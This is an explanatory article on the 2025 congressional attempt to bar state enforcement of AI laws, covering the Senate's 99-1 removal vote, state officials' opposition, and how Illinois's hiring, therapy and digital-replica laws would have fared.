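# JB Pritzker and the 2025 congressional moratorium on state AI laws

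## What was the moratorium, and how did the Senate come to remove it?

JB Pritzker, a Democrat, has been governor of Illinois since January 2019. He signs or vetoes the bills the state legislature passes, including those on artificial intelligence.

In the spring of 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing most of their own AI laws, including Illinois's rules on AI in hiring. The budget bill that the House passed on May 22 contained a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them. Governors and state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to oppose the moratorium, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Understanding the six weeks in between requires some knowledge of how Congress overrides state law and how it passes budgets.

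### Preemption and the budget rules

When a valid federal law conflicts with a state law, the Constitution gives the federal law priority, which lawyers call preemption. Congress often preempts state laws by writing a national standard, so that a company follows one federal rule instead of many state ones. The moratorium would have suspended the state rules without setting a national standard to replace them. Hung (2026), in a law article on preemption, treats this as a different sort of case, because such a statute not only displaces conflicting rules but threatens to erase "the space for any local voice" for a decade.

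In practice, most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, the number required to end a filibuster, in which senators block a bill by refusing to let debate close. Republicans held 53 seats in 2025. Budget reconciliation, a special procedure for bills on taxes, spending and debt, requires only a simple majority. Republicans used it for President Trump's tax and spending package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which originally included the moratorium.

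Reconciliation bills are subject to the Byrd rule, which keeps out provisions without a real budgetary effect. Any senator can object to such a provision. The parliamentarian, a nonpartisan Senate official, advises whether the objection is sound, and if it is, the provision is removed unless 60 senators vote to waive the rule. That many votes are hard to get. On the night of the moratorium vote, according to the Congressional Record (2025), 54 senators voted to waive a related budget rule to allow a bigger tax deduction for teachers, and the deduction still failed. A ban on enforcing state AI laws has no obvious connection with federal money, so its supporters had to create one.

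### The text the House passed

The moratorium began in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, whose majority staff published draft language on May 11, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Tech Policy Press (2025) reports that the committee approved it at its May 13 session.

Nine days later, the House passed the *One Big Beautiful Bill Act*. Under section 43201(c), "no State or political subdivision thereof may enforce," for ten years after enactment, any law or regulation of its own "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce." Political subdivisions include cities and counties. State legislatures could still have passed AI laws, but the states could not have enforced them until the ten years ended.

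The committee draft, as Zweifel-Keegan quoted it before the May 13 session, covered any law "regulating" AI and did not mention interstate commerce. IAPP noted that the House added the commerce wording and an exemption for criminal penalties before the floor vote. The commerce wording probably narrowed the ban very little, since nearly all commercial software crosses state lines. The criminal exemption mattered more, because a state could still have prosecuted someone under, for example, a criminal law against AI-generated sexual images of children.

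The House took its definition of "artificial intelligence" from a 2020 federal statute, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals set by people. Its definition of "automated decision system" was broader. It covered any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that issues a "simplified output," such as a score, classification or recommendation, if that output materially influences or replaces a human decision. An ordinary statistical model used to score prospective tenants would fit this second definition, though few people would call it AI.

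Apart from the criminal exemption, a state law escaped the moratorium only if it met all of these conditions:

- Its primary purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI, to help people deploy or operate it, or to streamline procedures such as licensing, permitting, zoning and procurement so that they adopt it more easily.
- It put no substantive requirement on AI (on design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability or taxes, among other things) unless federal law imposed the requirement, or a generally applicable law imposed it in the same way on non-AI systems doing comparable work.
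- It charged no fee or bond unless the amount was reasonable, based on cost, and the same for comparable non-AI systems.

The bill joins these conditions with "and," so a law must meet all of them to qualify. A state's general law against hiring discrimination, for example, may treat software that ranks job applicants exactly as it treats any other screening method. But the law's primary purpose is not to help anyone deploy AI, so on a literal reading it does not qualify. A state defending it would have had to argue that a general law does not "regulate" AI in the first place. Perhaps a court would have agreed, but the House bill left that question to be litigated during the ten-year moratorium.

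The bill passed the House 215 to 214, with one member voting present. The House Republican Cloakroom's *Wednesday May 21st 2025* (2025), a summary of the day's floor votes, lists the result under May 21 because the House was still in that legislative day. All the yes votes came from Republicans, while two Republicans and all 212 Democrats who voted opposed the bill. Members were voting on the whole package, so the count is poor evidence of their views on AI.

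Even sympathetic senators doubted that the clause would last. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told reporters that the country could not have "a patchwork of 50 states" on AI, using supporters' usual word for differing state rules. But he was unsure whether the ban could get through Senate procedure, Fortune (2025) reported on May 16. The House had placed the ban beside a $500 million appropriation for AI at the Commerce Department, but that money did not depend on whether states complied.

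### Cruz's broadband condition

The Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Texas Republican Ted Cruz, released its version on June 5, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Cruz proposed adding $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program (BEAD), a $42.5 billion federal fund that pays states to extend internet access. Instead of a flat prohibition, his version made compliance with the moratorium a condition of receiving the money.

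The change satisfied the parliamentarian, who announced on Saturday, June 21 that the provision met the Byrd rule. According to Axios (2025), it qualified because parts of the section now had a small budgetary effect in Congressional Budget Office estimates, and a $25 million set-aside for bulk purchasing of AI infrastructure also helped. By then, Cruz's text called the moratorium a "temporary pause," though it still ran for ten years.

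Democrats objected that far more than $500 million was at stake. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the committee, explained why in a memo, *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*. A federal agency first commits BEAD money to a state, and the state then commits it to the companies that build the network. Cantwell pointed out that the states had their allocations but had not yet committed any of the money to builders. Cruz's text blocked new commitments under "this section," and that section was the entire BEAD statute. It also let the agency take back money from a state that did not comply and redistribute it with the moratorium as a condition.

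Cantwell gave the example of Utah, a Republican state with $317 million from the fund and a law requiring businesses to disclose when a customer is dealing with generative AI. She said Utah would have had to certify compliance with the moratorium or risk losing the $317 million, even if it wanted none of the new money.

Cruz maintained that the condition applied only to the $500 million, but Cantwell's reading of the June text seems stronger. In a legal memo drafted on June 26, Arnold and Bullock (2025) concluded that the plain wording would affect the full $42.5 billion, and that a court would most likely, though not certainly, read it that way. The parliamentarian also had doubts. She reopened her review that week and called for a rewrite, senators told Axios (*Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review*, 2025). Her final advice came the next day. A release from Senate Democrats,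 quoted in Axios's *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025), said the provision was in order "as long as the conditions only apply to the new $500 million."

Many had expected the Byrd rule to block the moratorium. It survived because, at least on the parliamentarian's terms, it had shrunk from a nationwide ban to a condition that a state could avoid by turning down a fairly small grant.

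### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

The remaining obstacle was Republican votes. Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators thought their own states' AI laws were worth keeping, and some disliked putting popular internet grants at risk. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect state laws on children's online safety and on the use of performers' voices and likenesses. She and Cruz agreed on a new version of the moratorium over the weekend of June 28 and 29.

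Their amendment, number 2602, cut the moratorium from ten years to five and loosened the exceptions. A generally applicable law could now qualify even if its main purpose was not to promote AI, because the drafters changed "and" to "or." The amendment listed examples of laws that could qualify, including those on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material and a person's name, image, voice or likeness. It left out the House's exemption for criminal penalties.

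A law on the list kept its protection only if it dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden." A company facing a child-safety suit could have argued that the law burdened its AI system too heavily, and a judge would have had to decide what "undue" meant. Cantwell attacked the deal on roughly these grounds in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*, calling it a "brand-new shield against litigation and state regulation" for AI and social media companies.

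Cantwell and Cruz were also still disputing the funding on June 30, as senators began a marathon of amendment votes. Cantwell warned that all of the BEAD money could be at risk and Cruz denied it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). The text of amendment 2602 gave each some support. The moratorium bound only states that took some of the new $500 million. But if a state took any of it and then enforced a forbidden AI law, the agency could withdraw "grant funds awarded" to that state, a phrase not limited to the new money.

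Blackburn gave up on the deal late that Monday. In a statement that CFO Dive reported, she thanked Cruz for trying and called the language "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most." She then joined Cantwell on an amendment to delete the provision.

### The vote of July 1

Shortly after four in the morning on July 1, Cruz told the Senate that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement" and that it "would have passed easily" if the other side had not backed out. (The Congressional Record prints the debate under June 30, the day the sitting began.) He blamed outside interests, and named China, California's governor Gavin Newsom, Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass, the New York mayoral candidate Zohran Mamdani and the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten. He did not name Pritzker. Cruz then withdrew amendment 2602 and suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment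 by voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted, but Blackburn asked for a roll call.

Her amendment, number 2814, read in full "Strike section 40012." It deleted the section of the Senate's bill that contained the moratorium, the $500 million and the purchasing scheme. The roll call began at 4:09 a.m. and ended by 4:24, according to the Senate Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025), a running log of the session. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1. Both Illinois senators, the Democrats Dick Durbin and Tammy Duckworth, voted for it. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who did not speak in the short debate, cast the only vote against it.

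Blackburn offered the amendment for herself and Cantwell, and the Congressional Record lists Amy Klobuchar, Lisa Murkowski and Andy Kim as later cosponsors. *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025), a notice from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, also names Susan Collins as a sponsor.

The Senate passed the rest of the bill at noon by 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie. The House accepted the Senate's text two days later, and the bill became law on July 4 without a moratorium, leaving state AI laws unchanged. Senators had not voted on whether preemption is a good idea, and Congress could still try it again in another bill.

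The tally also makes the Senate look far more united than it had been a few hours earlier. Cruz voted to strike the provision he had spent a month defending, as did Moreno, who in May had wanted a single national rule. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strike AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) lists White House technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks among the provision's backers and describes it as a top priority for Microsoft and Meta. Cruz's claim that the compromise would have passed easily is an interested party's guess, but Andrews, in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, also reported momentum behind it until Blackburn withdrew.

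The swing probably happened because the provision looked lost, and Republicans who liked it then had little to gain from going on record for it in the 4 a.m. vote. An amendment fails on a tie, as one on school vouchers had that same night at 50 to 50. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to strike, four Republicans were enough to carry the motion, and Blackburn, Murkowski and Collins already made three.

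The amendment's two leading sponsors had not ruled out federal action either. Blackburn told the Senate she regretted that the compromise had failed, and complained that Congress had passed no online privacy law or protection for performers' likenesses while the states had acted. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell welcomed the result partly because it left room to work on "a new federal framework" for AI.

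## Why did governors and attorneys general oppose it, and what did supporters answer?

State attorneys general wrote to Congress within three days of the House committee's vote on the moratorium. State legislators did the same at the start of June, and a group of Republican governors wrote four days before the Senate removed the moratorium.

### The three letters

Forty attorneys general signed the first letter, which they announced on May 16, 2025. A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer and enforces its consumer protection and civil rights laws, so the moratorium would have limited the signers' own powers. According to the Tennessee Attorney General's *TN Attorney General Co-Leads Bipartisan Letter to Congress Opposing Budget Amendment* (2025), Republican Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee, Democrat Phil Weiser of Colorado, and the attorneys general of New Hampshire and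 Vermont led the effort. The signers called the moratorium "wholly destructive of reasonable state efforts to prevent known harms," a passage that also appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*.

A group of 260 state lawmakers from all 50 states sent Congress their own letter on June 3. MacKenzie, in *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*, counts 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent. Brandon Guffey, a Republican in South Carolina's House, and Liz Larson, a Democrat in South Dakota's Senate, led the effort. They argued that states and cities can react to new technology faster than Congress or federal agencies can, according to StateScoop's *State lawmakers push back on federal proposal to limit AI regulation*. Several advocacy groups organized the letter, including Encode, Common Sense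 and the Transparency Coalition, according to the coalition's own account, *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. The signers were a small fraction of the country's more than 7,000 state legislators, and the organizers probably sought the nearly even party split.

On June 27, 2025, seventeen Republican governors wrote to Senate Majority Leader John Thune and House Speaker Mike Johnson, asking them to remove the provision before the bill reached the president. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, led the group, which included Brian Kemp of Georgia, Spencer Cox of Utah and Bill Lee of Tennessee. They wrote that states had already passed sensible AI laws, such as Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people and Utah's disclosure rule.

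Neither Pritzker nor any other Democrat signed this letter. The signers twice described themselves as "Republican Governors" and called the rest of the budget bill "a win for the American people."

### The Democratic governors

No joint letter from Democratic governors or statement from the National Governors Association, the bipartisan body that represents governors in Washington, has been found opposing the moratorium before July 1, 2025. The governors' association also did not sign a June 26 joint letter in which NASCIO (2025), the association of state chief information officers, and five other organizations of state and local governments opposed the moratorium. Individual governors may have lobbied senators privately.

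Some Democratic governors objected individually. Kathy Hochul of New York gave the moratorium one paragraph of a June 5 letter to Senate leaders, calling it a "highly-problematic and broad prohibition." The U.S. Climate Alliance (2025), a coalition of governors, reprinted her letter with others on the same bill from Janet Mills of Maine and Josh Stein of North Carolina, neither of whom mentioned the moratorium. Mills wrote mainly about health coverage and food aid, and Stein about clean energy tax credits. Democratic governors may have had bigger losses to worry about in this bill, although a climate group's collection would naturally favor letters on energy.

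Jared Polis of Colorado, also a Democrat, sided with the supporters. His spokeswoman said in May that he favored "pre-empting state law for several years" so that Congress could write a national solution, according to CPR News' *As Colorado wrestles with how to regulate AI in business decisions* (2025). His office added that the period would ideally be shorter than ten years. When Polis signed Colorado's law against AI discrimination in 2024, he asked Congress to take over the subject. Weiser, Colorado's attorney general, meanwhile helped lead the letter against the moratorium.

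### The case against the moratorium

Most of the opponents' complaints stemmed from the lack of a federal standard. The Republican governors objected to waiting for "as-yet-unwritten regulations" from Congress. Jeff Jackson, North Carolina's Democratic attorney general and a former congressman, expressed some sympathy for small companies facing many state laws in Axios' *Q&A with North Carolina attorney general Jeff Jackson* (2025), but saw the alternative as "the overwhelming likelihood of nothing." He recalled that when he served in the House, its majority leadership sent word that it would block all AI bills, even narrow bipartisan ones.

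Supporters answered that the moratorium would give Congress time to act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who co-chaired the House's bipartisan AI task force, called it a stopgap and warned of limited "legislative runway" before the states got too far ahead. But nothing in the House text obliged Congress to legislate during the ten years, and companies freed from state rules would have had less reason to press for federal ones. In February 2026 Obernolte partly backed away from his argument, describing the moratorium as "a messaging amendment" that he had never expected to get out of committee, according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026). He now wanted Congress to pass preemption and a regulatory framework in one bill, which is close to what many of the 2025 opponents had asked for.

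The moratorium would also have applied to laws already in force. The attorneys general said it would affect "hundreds of existing and pending state laws," some many years old. Republicans replied that ordinary consumer protection claims would survive (Privacy Daily, *House Republican AI moratorium doesn't block consumer protection claims*, 2025). The House bill's strict conditions for general laws made that doubtful.

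Some opponents exaggerated too. *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (Governor of California, 2025), which Gavin Newsom's office released on June 17, listed California's ban on AI-generated child pornography among the laws at risk. But the House version exempted criminal penalties, so prosecutors could still have enforced such a ban. The Republican governors wrote that the provision would "strip the right of any state to regulate this technology in any way." By June 27, though, the Senate's version bound only states that took federal money.

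Both opponents and some supporters objected to the moratorium's length. Weiser thought it a huge mistake to bar state action for ten years "just as we are beginning to grasp AI's potential benefits and harms." In *How The U.S. “One Big Beautiful Bill” Will Shape AI Regulation*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2025) saw the same uncertainty as a reason to pause. He argued that while a technology is new and poorly understood, companies can use exaggerated fears to win rules that hurt their competitors, especially developers of open-source models. A pause, in his view, would let regulators learn first. But he conceded that ten years was perhaps "a step too far" and suggested a two-year moratorium covering only the worst proposals.

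Ng's own examples weaken the case for a ban of any length. He disliked a California bill on the safety of advanced models and an early Texas bill, but the ordinary political process stopped what he feared in both states. Newsom vetoed the California bill, and Texas legislators cut theirs back heavily before the governor signed it. Hochul had not yet decided on his third example, a New York bill on advanced models, when he wrote. In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT was less than three years old, and a ten-year moratorium would have lasted until 2035.

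Opponents also objected to how the provision moved through Congress. The Republican governors complained that Congress was "burying" it in the budget bill "without a thoughtful public debate." The best evidence for this came from Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill. On June 3 she admitted that she had not known about the moratorium, which was on pages 278 and 279, and would have voted no if she had. Supporters could point to a House hearing on AI regulation on May 21, but that was eight days after the committee had approved the text and one day before the House passed it. Obernolte told Privacy Daily that Republicans had made a "pretty straightforward case" for a link to the budget. The parliamentarian eventually accepted such a link for the Senate's version, but that ruling decided only whether the provision could stay in the bill and did not address the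 lack of debate on AI policy.

The objection about broadband money came last, because Cruz added the funding condition only on June 5, after the attorneys general and state lawmakers had written. NASCIO and its partners argued on June 26 that the condition would punish rural and underserved places that rely on such funds for telemedicine, distance learning and precision agriculture. Cruz replied that only the new $500 million was at stake. The parliamentarian soon insisted on that limit, but the final compromise left it in some doubt.

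### The supporters' case

The supporters' best argument was the cost of complying with many different laws. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told Cruz's committee on May 8 that he could hardly imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulations." The next day, Frazier and Thierer (2025) published *1,000 AI Bills*, which counted a thousand AI bills introduced in a little over four months. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, also cited the number of bills as the reason for a moratorium. But the number of bills is a poor measure of cost, because states pass only a small share of them and companies have to comply only with those.

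Altman testified three days before the House committee published the moratorium. He asked for "one federal framework that is light touch" (Brown, 2025, *OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman testifies on AI competition in Senate hearing*). When Senator Brian Schatz asked him whether self-regulation was enough, he answered, "No, I think some policy is good." The moratorium would have given him relief from state laws without creating the federal framework he wanted.

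Both sides used privacy law as a precedent. Congress never passed a general privacy law, so states wrote their own, and Obernolte said in February 2025 that the country "absolutely cannot allow that to happen on AI," according to Route Fifty's *Lawmaker warns of 'patchwork' state AI laws* (2025). The attorneys general of six Democratic-led states in effect defended the states' approach. On June 23 they wrote to Senate leaders that fears of a patchwork were overstated because states build on one another's laws, according to Fox Rothschild's *Six State Attorneys General Object to Proposed AI Enforcement Moratorium* (2025). OpenAI lawyer Ben Rossen partly agreed, calling the privacy patchwork "not ideal" but "manageable" because the laws share concepts, according to IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state-level powers*. He doubted that AI laws would be as consistent,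 and he may have been right, since states did not even define "AI" the same way.

Small firms would feel the cost most, because large companies can spread their legal bills over more customers. The Reason Foundation's *Governor Polis signed Colorado's restrictive AI law but supports a federal moratorium* cites an estimate of about $20,000 per company in the first year for a California rule on algorithmic decisions. That rule applies to larger businesses than Colorado's law does, and costs would not multiply by fifty where states require similar paperwork. States can also exempt small firms. In 2025, Colorado legislators considered exempting companies with under $10 million in investment and $5 million in revenue, but they shelved the bill in May, so startups there could not count on an exemption.

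Cruz put more weight on China. "America has to beat China in the AI race," he said when he opened the May 8 hearing (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). As evidence, he said Europe's economy had been about the size of America's in 1993 but was now much smaller, and he attributed the gap to technology and shale energy. Of the two, only technology has much to do with regulating software. Altman agreed that requiring government approval before releasing AI systems would be "disastrous," and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, extended the warning to state approval rules. But the moratorium covered far milder laws, such as disclosure rules. When senators asked how to win the race, the executives talked mostly about electricity, chips and skilled workers. Smith said the slowest permit for a data center was a federal wetlands permit.

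Cruz also cited Congress's 1998 moratorium on internet taxes as a precedent, crediting it with helping e-commerce grow. He called it a ten-year moratorium, but the original law ran for three years, and Congress kept renewing it until it made the ban permanent in 2016. The example also helps his opponents, because it shows that a temporary ban on state action can become permanent. In addition, the 1998 moratorium concerned taxes and left states free to protect online customers from fraud.

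Finally, supporters held that Congress should regulate a national market. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner complained that California and New York could impose their rules on everyone else. This argument is persuasive for laws on how companies build AI models, since a developer will rarely build a separate model for each state, but much less so for laws on how people use them. For example, an Illinois rule for employers who screen applicants with AI does not affect a Texas employer hiring Texans.

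Some opponents accepted part of this argument. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the groups behind the state lawmakers' letter, saw "room for a debate" on preempting selected laws if Congress passed a federal framework. But NASCIO and its partners opposed any future preemption. In June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a narrower draft that would preempt state laws on the development of AI models for three years, and 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote to oppose it, according to the Office of Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026).

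### Did the letters change the Senate's mind?

The letter writers and their allies later took credit for the moratorium's removal. Sanders's office titled its July 1 announcement *Following Calls from Sanders, AI Regulatory Moratorium Removed*, though she also thanked Blackburn. In November 2025, NASCIO (2025) recalled that state and local associations had shared their concerns "and Congress agreed." That month, the office of Illinois Attorney General Kwame Raoul said in *Attorney General Raoul Pushes Back on Latest Attempt by Congress* (2025) that he and his colleagues had "successfully opposed" the ban. These claims come from interested parties, and the timing alone does not prove them.

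Blackburn's words are better evidence, because her withdrawal ended the compromise. She told the Senate that she and Cruz had not found a version that would protect "our governors, our state legislators, our attorney generals" and House members who were worried, according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Senators Oppose 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation* (2025) reports that she had also appeared at a June 18 briefing with Cantwell, Washington's attorney general and her own state's attorney general, Skrmetti. Her governor had signed the June 27 letter.

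Yet Blackburn made her deal with Cruz the weekend after that letter, so the governors had not kept her from compromising. According to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025), she withdrew after advocacy groups attacked a loophole in the deal that they said would remove Tennessee's protections for children and artists. In her statement on withdrawing, quoted in FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025), she worried that technology companies would "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives."

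Cantwell cited the 17 governors and 40 attorneys general in her statement after the vote, and her office had circulated their words before it. She opposed the moratorium independently of their letters, but used them to support her case. Brown and O'Brien (2025) noted in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that Cruz blamed "outside interests" and did not mention the Republican state officials who had opposed him. Unions, religious groups, conservative commentators and bereaved parents had also lobbied against the provision, and nobody can cleanly separate their influence from that of state officials.

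The Republican governors' letter probably still mattered because of who had signed it. Their 17 states had 32 of the Senate's 53 Republicans, including Thune, and with the letter those senators could oppose the moratorium without seeming to side with Democrats. A letter from Pritzker could not have helped them in that way, and Illinois's two Democratic senators would almost certainly have voted to strike the moratorium whatever he wrote.

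## What did Illinois stand to lose, and how did its officials defend the state's role?

Four recent Illinois measures were most obviously at risk. Pritzker had signed three of them on August 9, 2024. One dealt with AI in employment, and the other two with digital copies of people's voices and likenesses. The fourth, a ban on AI therapists, was still going through the state legislature when the US House passed the moratorium.

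### The four measures

HB 3773 amends the Illinois Human Rights Act, the state's general law against discrimination. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0804*, an employer violates civil rights if it uses AI in recruiting, hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal and the AI "has the effect of" discriminating against a protected group. Nobody has to prove that the employer meant to discriminate. Employers may not use zip codes as a stand-in for race or another protected trait, and they must notify employees when they use AI for these decisions. The law covers any business with at least one employee in Illinois for at least 20 weeks of the year.

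HB 3773 began in 2023 as a measure on the use of "predictive data analytics" in employment and credit decisions. The state Senate dropped the credit rules and widened the employment rules to cover AI in general, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 3773 103rd General Assembly* (2024). The Senate passed that version 57 to 0, and the House accepted it 100 to 15. It was due to take effect on January 1, 2026. If the U.S. House moratorium had become law with the rest of the budget bill on July 4, 2025, Illinois could not have enforced HB 3773 until July 2035.

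The two laws on digital replicas protect people from realistic imitations of themselves. HB 4762, which took effect the day Pritzker signed it, deals with contracts. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0830* makes a clause unenforceable only if the clause lets a company use a replica in place of work the person would have done in person, the clause does not describe the intended uses reasonably specifically, and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate those rights. An actor whose lawyer negotiated the deal can therefore still sell replica rights on vague terms.

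HB 4875 applies to people who never signed a contract. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0836* forbids anyone to distribute a recording that they know contains an unauthorized replica. It exempts news, satire and political campaigns, among other uses. The law took effect on January 1, 2025, according to AGORA's *Illinois HB 4875 (Publicity Act)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws.

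HB 1806, sponsored by Representative Bob Morgan, a Deerfield Democrat, regulates the use of AI in psychotherapy. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* requires that a licensed professional conduct any therapy offered to the public in Illinois, including through "Internet-based artificial intelligence." Licensed therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and record-keeping, but they need the client's written consent before using it on recorded or transcribed sessions. They may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients, detect emotions, make independent treatment decisions, or write treatment plans that the therapist does not review. The state can impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. Religious counseling, peer support and self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy are exempt.

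The state Senate passed HB 1806 by 56 to 0 on May 22, 2025, the same day the moratorium passed the US House. The state House gave final approval on May 30 by 112 to 0, with one member voting present, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB1806* (2025). Democrats held 78 of the 118 seats, so at least 34 Republicans voted for the bill.

On June 23, two days after the Senate parliamentarian cleared Cruz's version of the moratorium, Miller (2025), in *Then again, maybe not*, warned readers of the Illinois political site Capitol Fax that the AI therapy ban might have no effect. The legislature sent the bill to Pritzker the next day. He signed it on August 1, a month after the US Senate had removed the moratorium, and the law took effect immediately. IDFPR's announcement, *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), presented the law as protecting both patients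 and therapists' jobs. Its only quotation came from Mario Treto, the head of the state's licensing department, who said people deserved care from "real, qualified professionals and not computer programs."

### Would the moratorium have blocked HB 3773?

Axios' *Illinois AI laws at risk in U.S. budget bill* reported on June 10, 2025, that the moratorium would nullify at least three Illinois AI laws for a decade. No court ever interpreted the moratorium, so lawyers could dispute some conclusions about how it would have applied to Illinois law.

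Suppose a Chicago warehouse company buys software that scores job applicants from 1 to 100, and the software consistently gives older applicants lower scores. Under the text the U.S. House of Representatives passed, the first question is whether HB 3773 limits, restricts or otherwise regulates an AI or automated decision system "entered into interstate commerce." The software issues a score that influences a human decision, so it fits the definition of an automated decision system. If the vendor sells it in several states, it has entered interstate commerce.

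A law that forbids employers to use a system in certain ways restricts the system in any ordinary sense of the word, so the reply Illinois could have made, that HB 3773 regulates employers and puts no duty on the software or its developer, seems weak. An employer that built its own tool and used it only in Illinois might have had more trouble invoking the moratorium, because the tool might never have entered interstate commerce.

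The moratorium's exemption for criminal penalties would not have covered HB 3773, which creates a civil rights violation. The other exemption required a law's primary purpose and effect to be removing obstacles to AI or helping people adopt it, and HB 3773 plainly fails that test. On a literal reading, that failure alone would have been enough to block the law.

Not every lawyer read the exemption that way. Goodwin's *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, described the moratorium as exempting any requirement that a generally applicable law imposes in the same manner on comparable non-AI systems. On that more generous reading, the three parts of HB 3773 could have had different fates:

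- The duty to notify employees would still have been blocked, because only the use of AI triggers it.
- The ban on discriminatory effects would have been arguable. It names only AI, but Illinois could have claimed that it spells out what the Human Rights Act already requires of any hiring method.
- The zip code rule had the best chance. Its wording does not clearly depend on AI at all, and would seem to cover a recruiter who sorts paper applications by neighborhood.

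Even on the stricter reading, an applicant rejected by the warehouse company might still have been able to sue under the Human Rights Act's older ban on hiring discrimination, if a court accepted that a general law does not "regulate" AI. The law firm DLA Piper also noted that the moratorium raised questions of interpretation.

### Would it have blocked HB 1806?

The therapy ban is an easier case, at least for most of its provisions. Suppose a California company advertises a chatbot to Illinois residents as a therapist. The chatbot is an AI system sold across state lines, and HB 1806 forbids the company to offer it as therapy. The penalty is civil, so the criminal exemption does not apply. The law's stated purpose is to protect people from unqualified providers, "including unregulated artificial intelligence systems," not to help companies deploy AI. The House moratorium would have blocked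 enforcement against the company unless Illinois could show that the rule did not regulate AI.

Illinois had its best chance of defending the licensing rule, which applies equally to a chatbot company, an unlicensed person who offers therapy, and a company selling a scripted program with no AI. The state could have described the case as ordinary enforcement of professional licensing. But the rule expressly mentions AI, and a judge might well have ruled against Illinois for that reason alone. The restrictions on licensed therapists are harder to defend because they apply only to AI. Illinois could not have used the licensing argument to justify forbidding therapists from using software that detects emotions.

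Illinois had stronger arguments for its replica laws than for either of these. Both replica laws cover copies made with AI "or other technology," and they regulate contracts and the distribution of recordings, not AI systems themselves. Illinois might also have argued that the laws are mostly enforced by individuals in court, not by the state. But the House text listed "civil liability" among the requirements that could disqualify a state law, which suggests that its drafters meant to include private lawsuits.

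The risk to Illinois changed as the Senate rewrote the provision. After the parliamentarian limited the condition to the new $500 million, the state could probably have kept all four measures by refusing its share. If it had taken the money under the Blackburn–Cruz compromise, the replica laws would have had a good claim to protection, because the amendment listed laws on a person's voice and likeness. HB 3773 might have benefited from the looser exception for general laws. HB 1806 was the most exposed, because the list did not mention professional licensing or health care.

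### What Illinois officials argued in May 2025

Morgan objected on May 16, the day after his therapy bill cleared a state Senate committee. *Rep. Morgan calls congressional AI proposal ‘as dumb as it is risky’* (Miller, 2025) printed his full statement. Morgan accepted that federal law often overrides state law, but said he could not think of another case of the federal government "locking out state action before the feds have passed any ..." He worried most about AI in security infrastructure, crime and health care.

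His objection to the order of events is strong. If the moratorium had kept Illinois from enforcing the therapy rules in HB 1806, no federal therapy rules would have replaced them. But the history is less clear-cut than he suggested, because the 1998 moratorium on internet taxes, which Cruz liked to cite, also stopped states from acting without creating a federal version of what it blocked. Morgan also went too far in saying that the committee draft would tie states' hands "in any way for 10 years without exception." The draft did make exceptions, but for laws that promoted AI.

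Kwame Raoul, the state's Democratic attorney general, announced in his office's *ATTORNEY GENERAL RAOUL JOINS BIPARTISAN COALITION URGING CONGRESS TO OPPOSE EFFORTS* (2025), also from May 16, that he had joined the letter from 40 attorneys general. He said people were already using AI to create child sexual abuse material and to attempt election interference, and that "states need the flexibility to respond to these new and emerging threats." The letter added that many future problems were "unforeseeable today."

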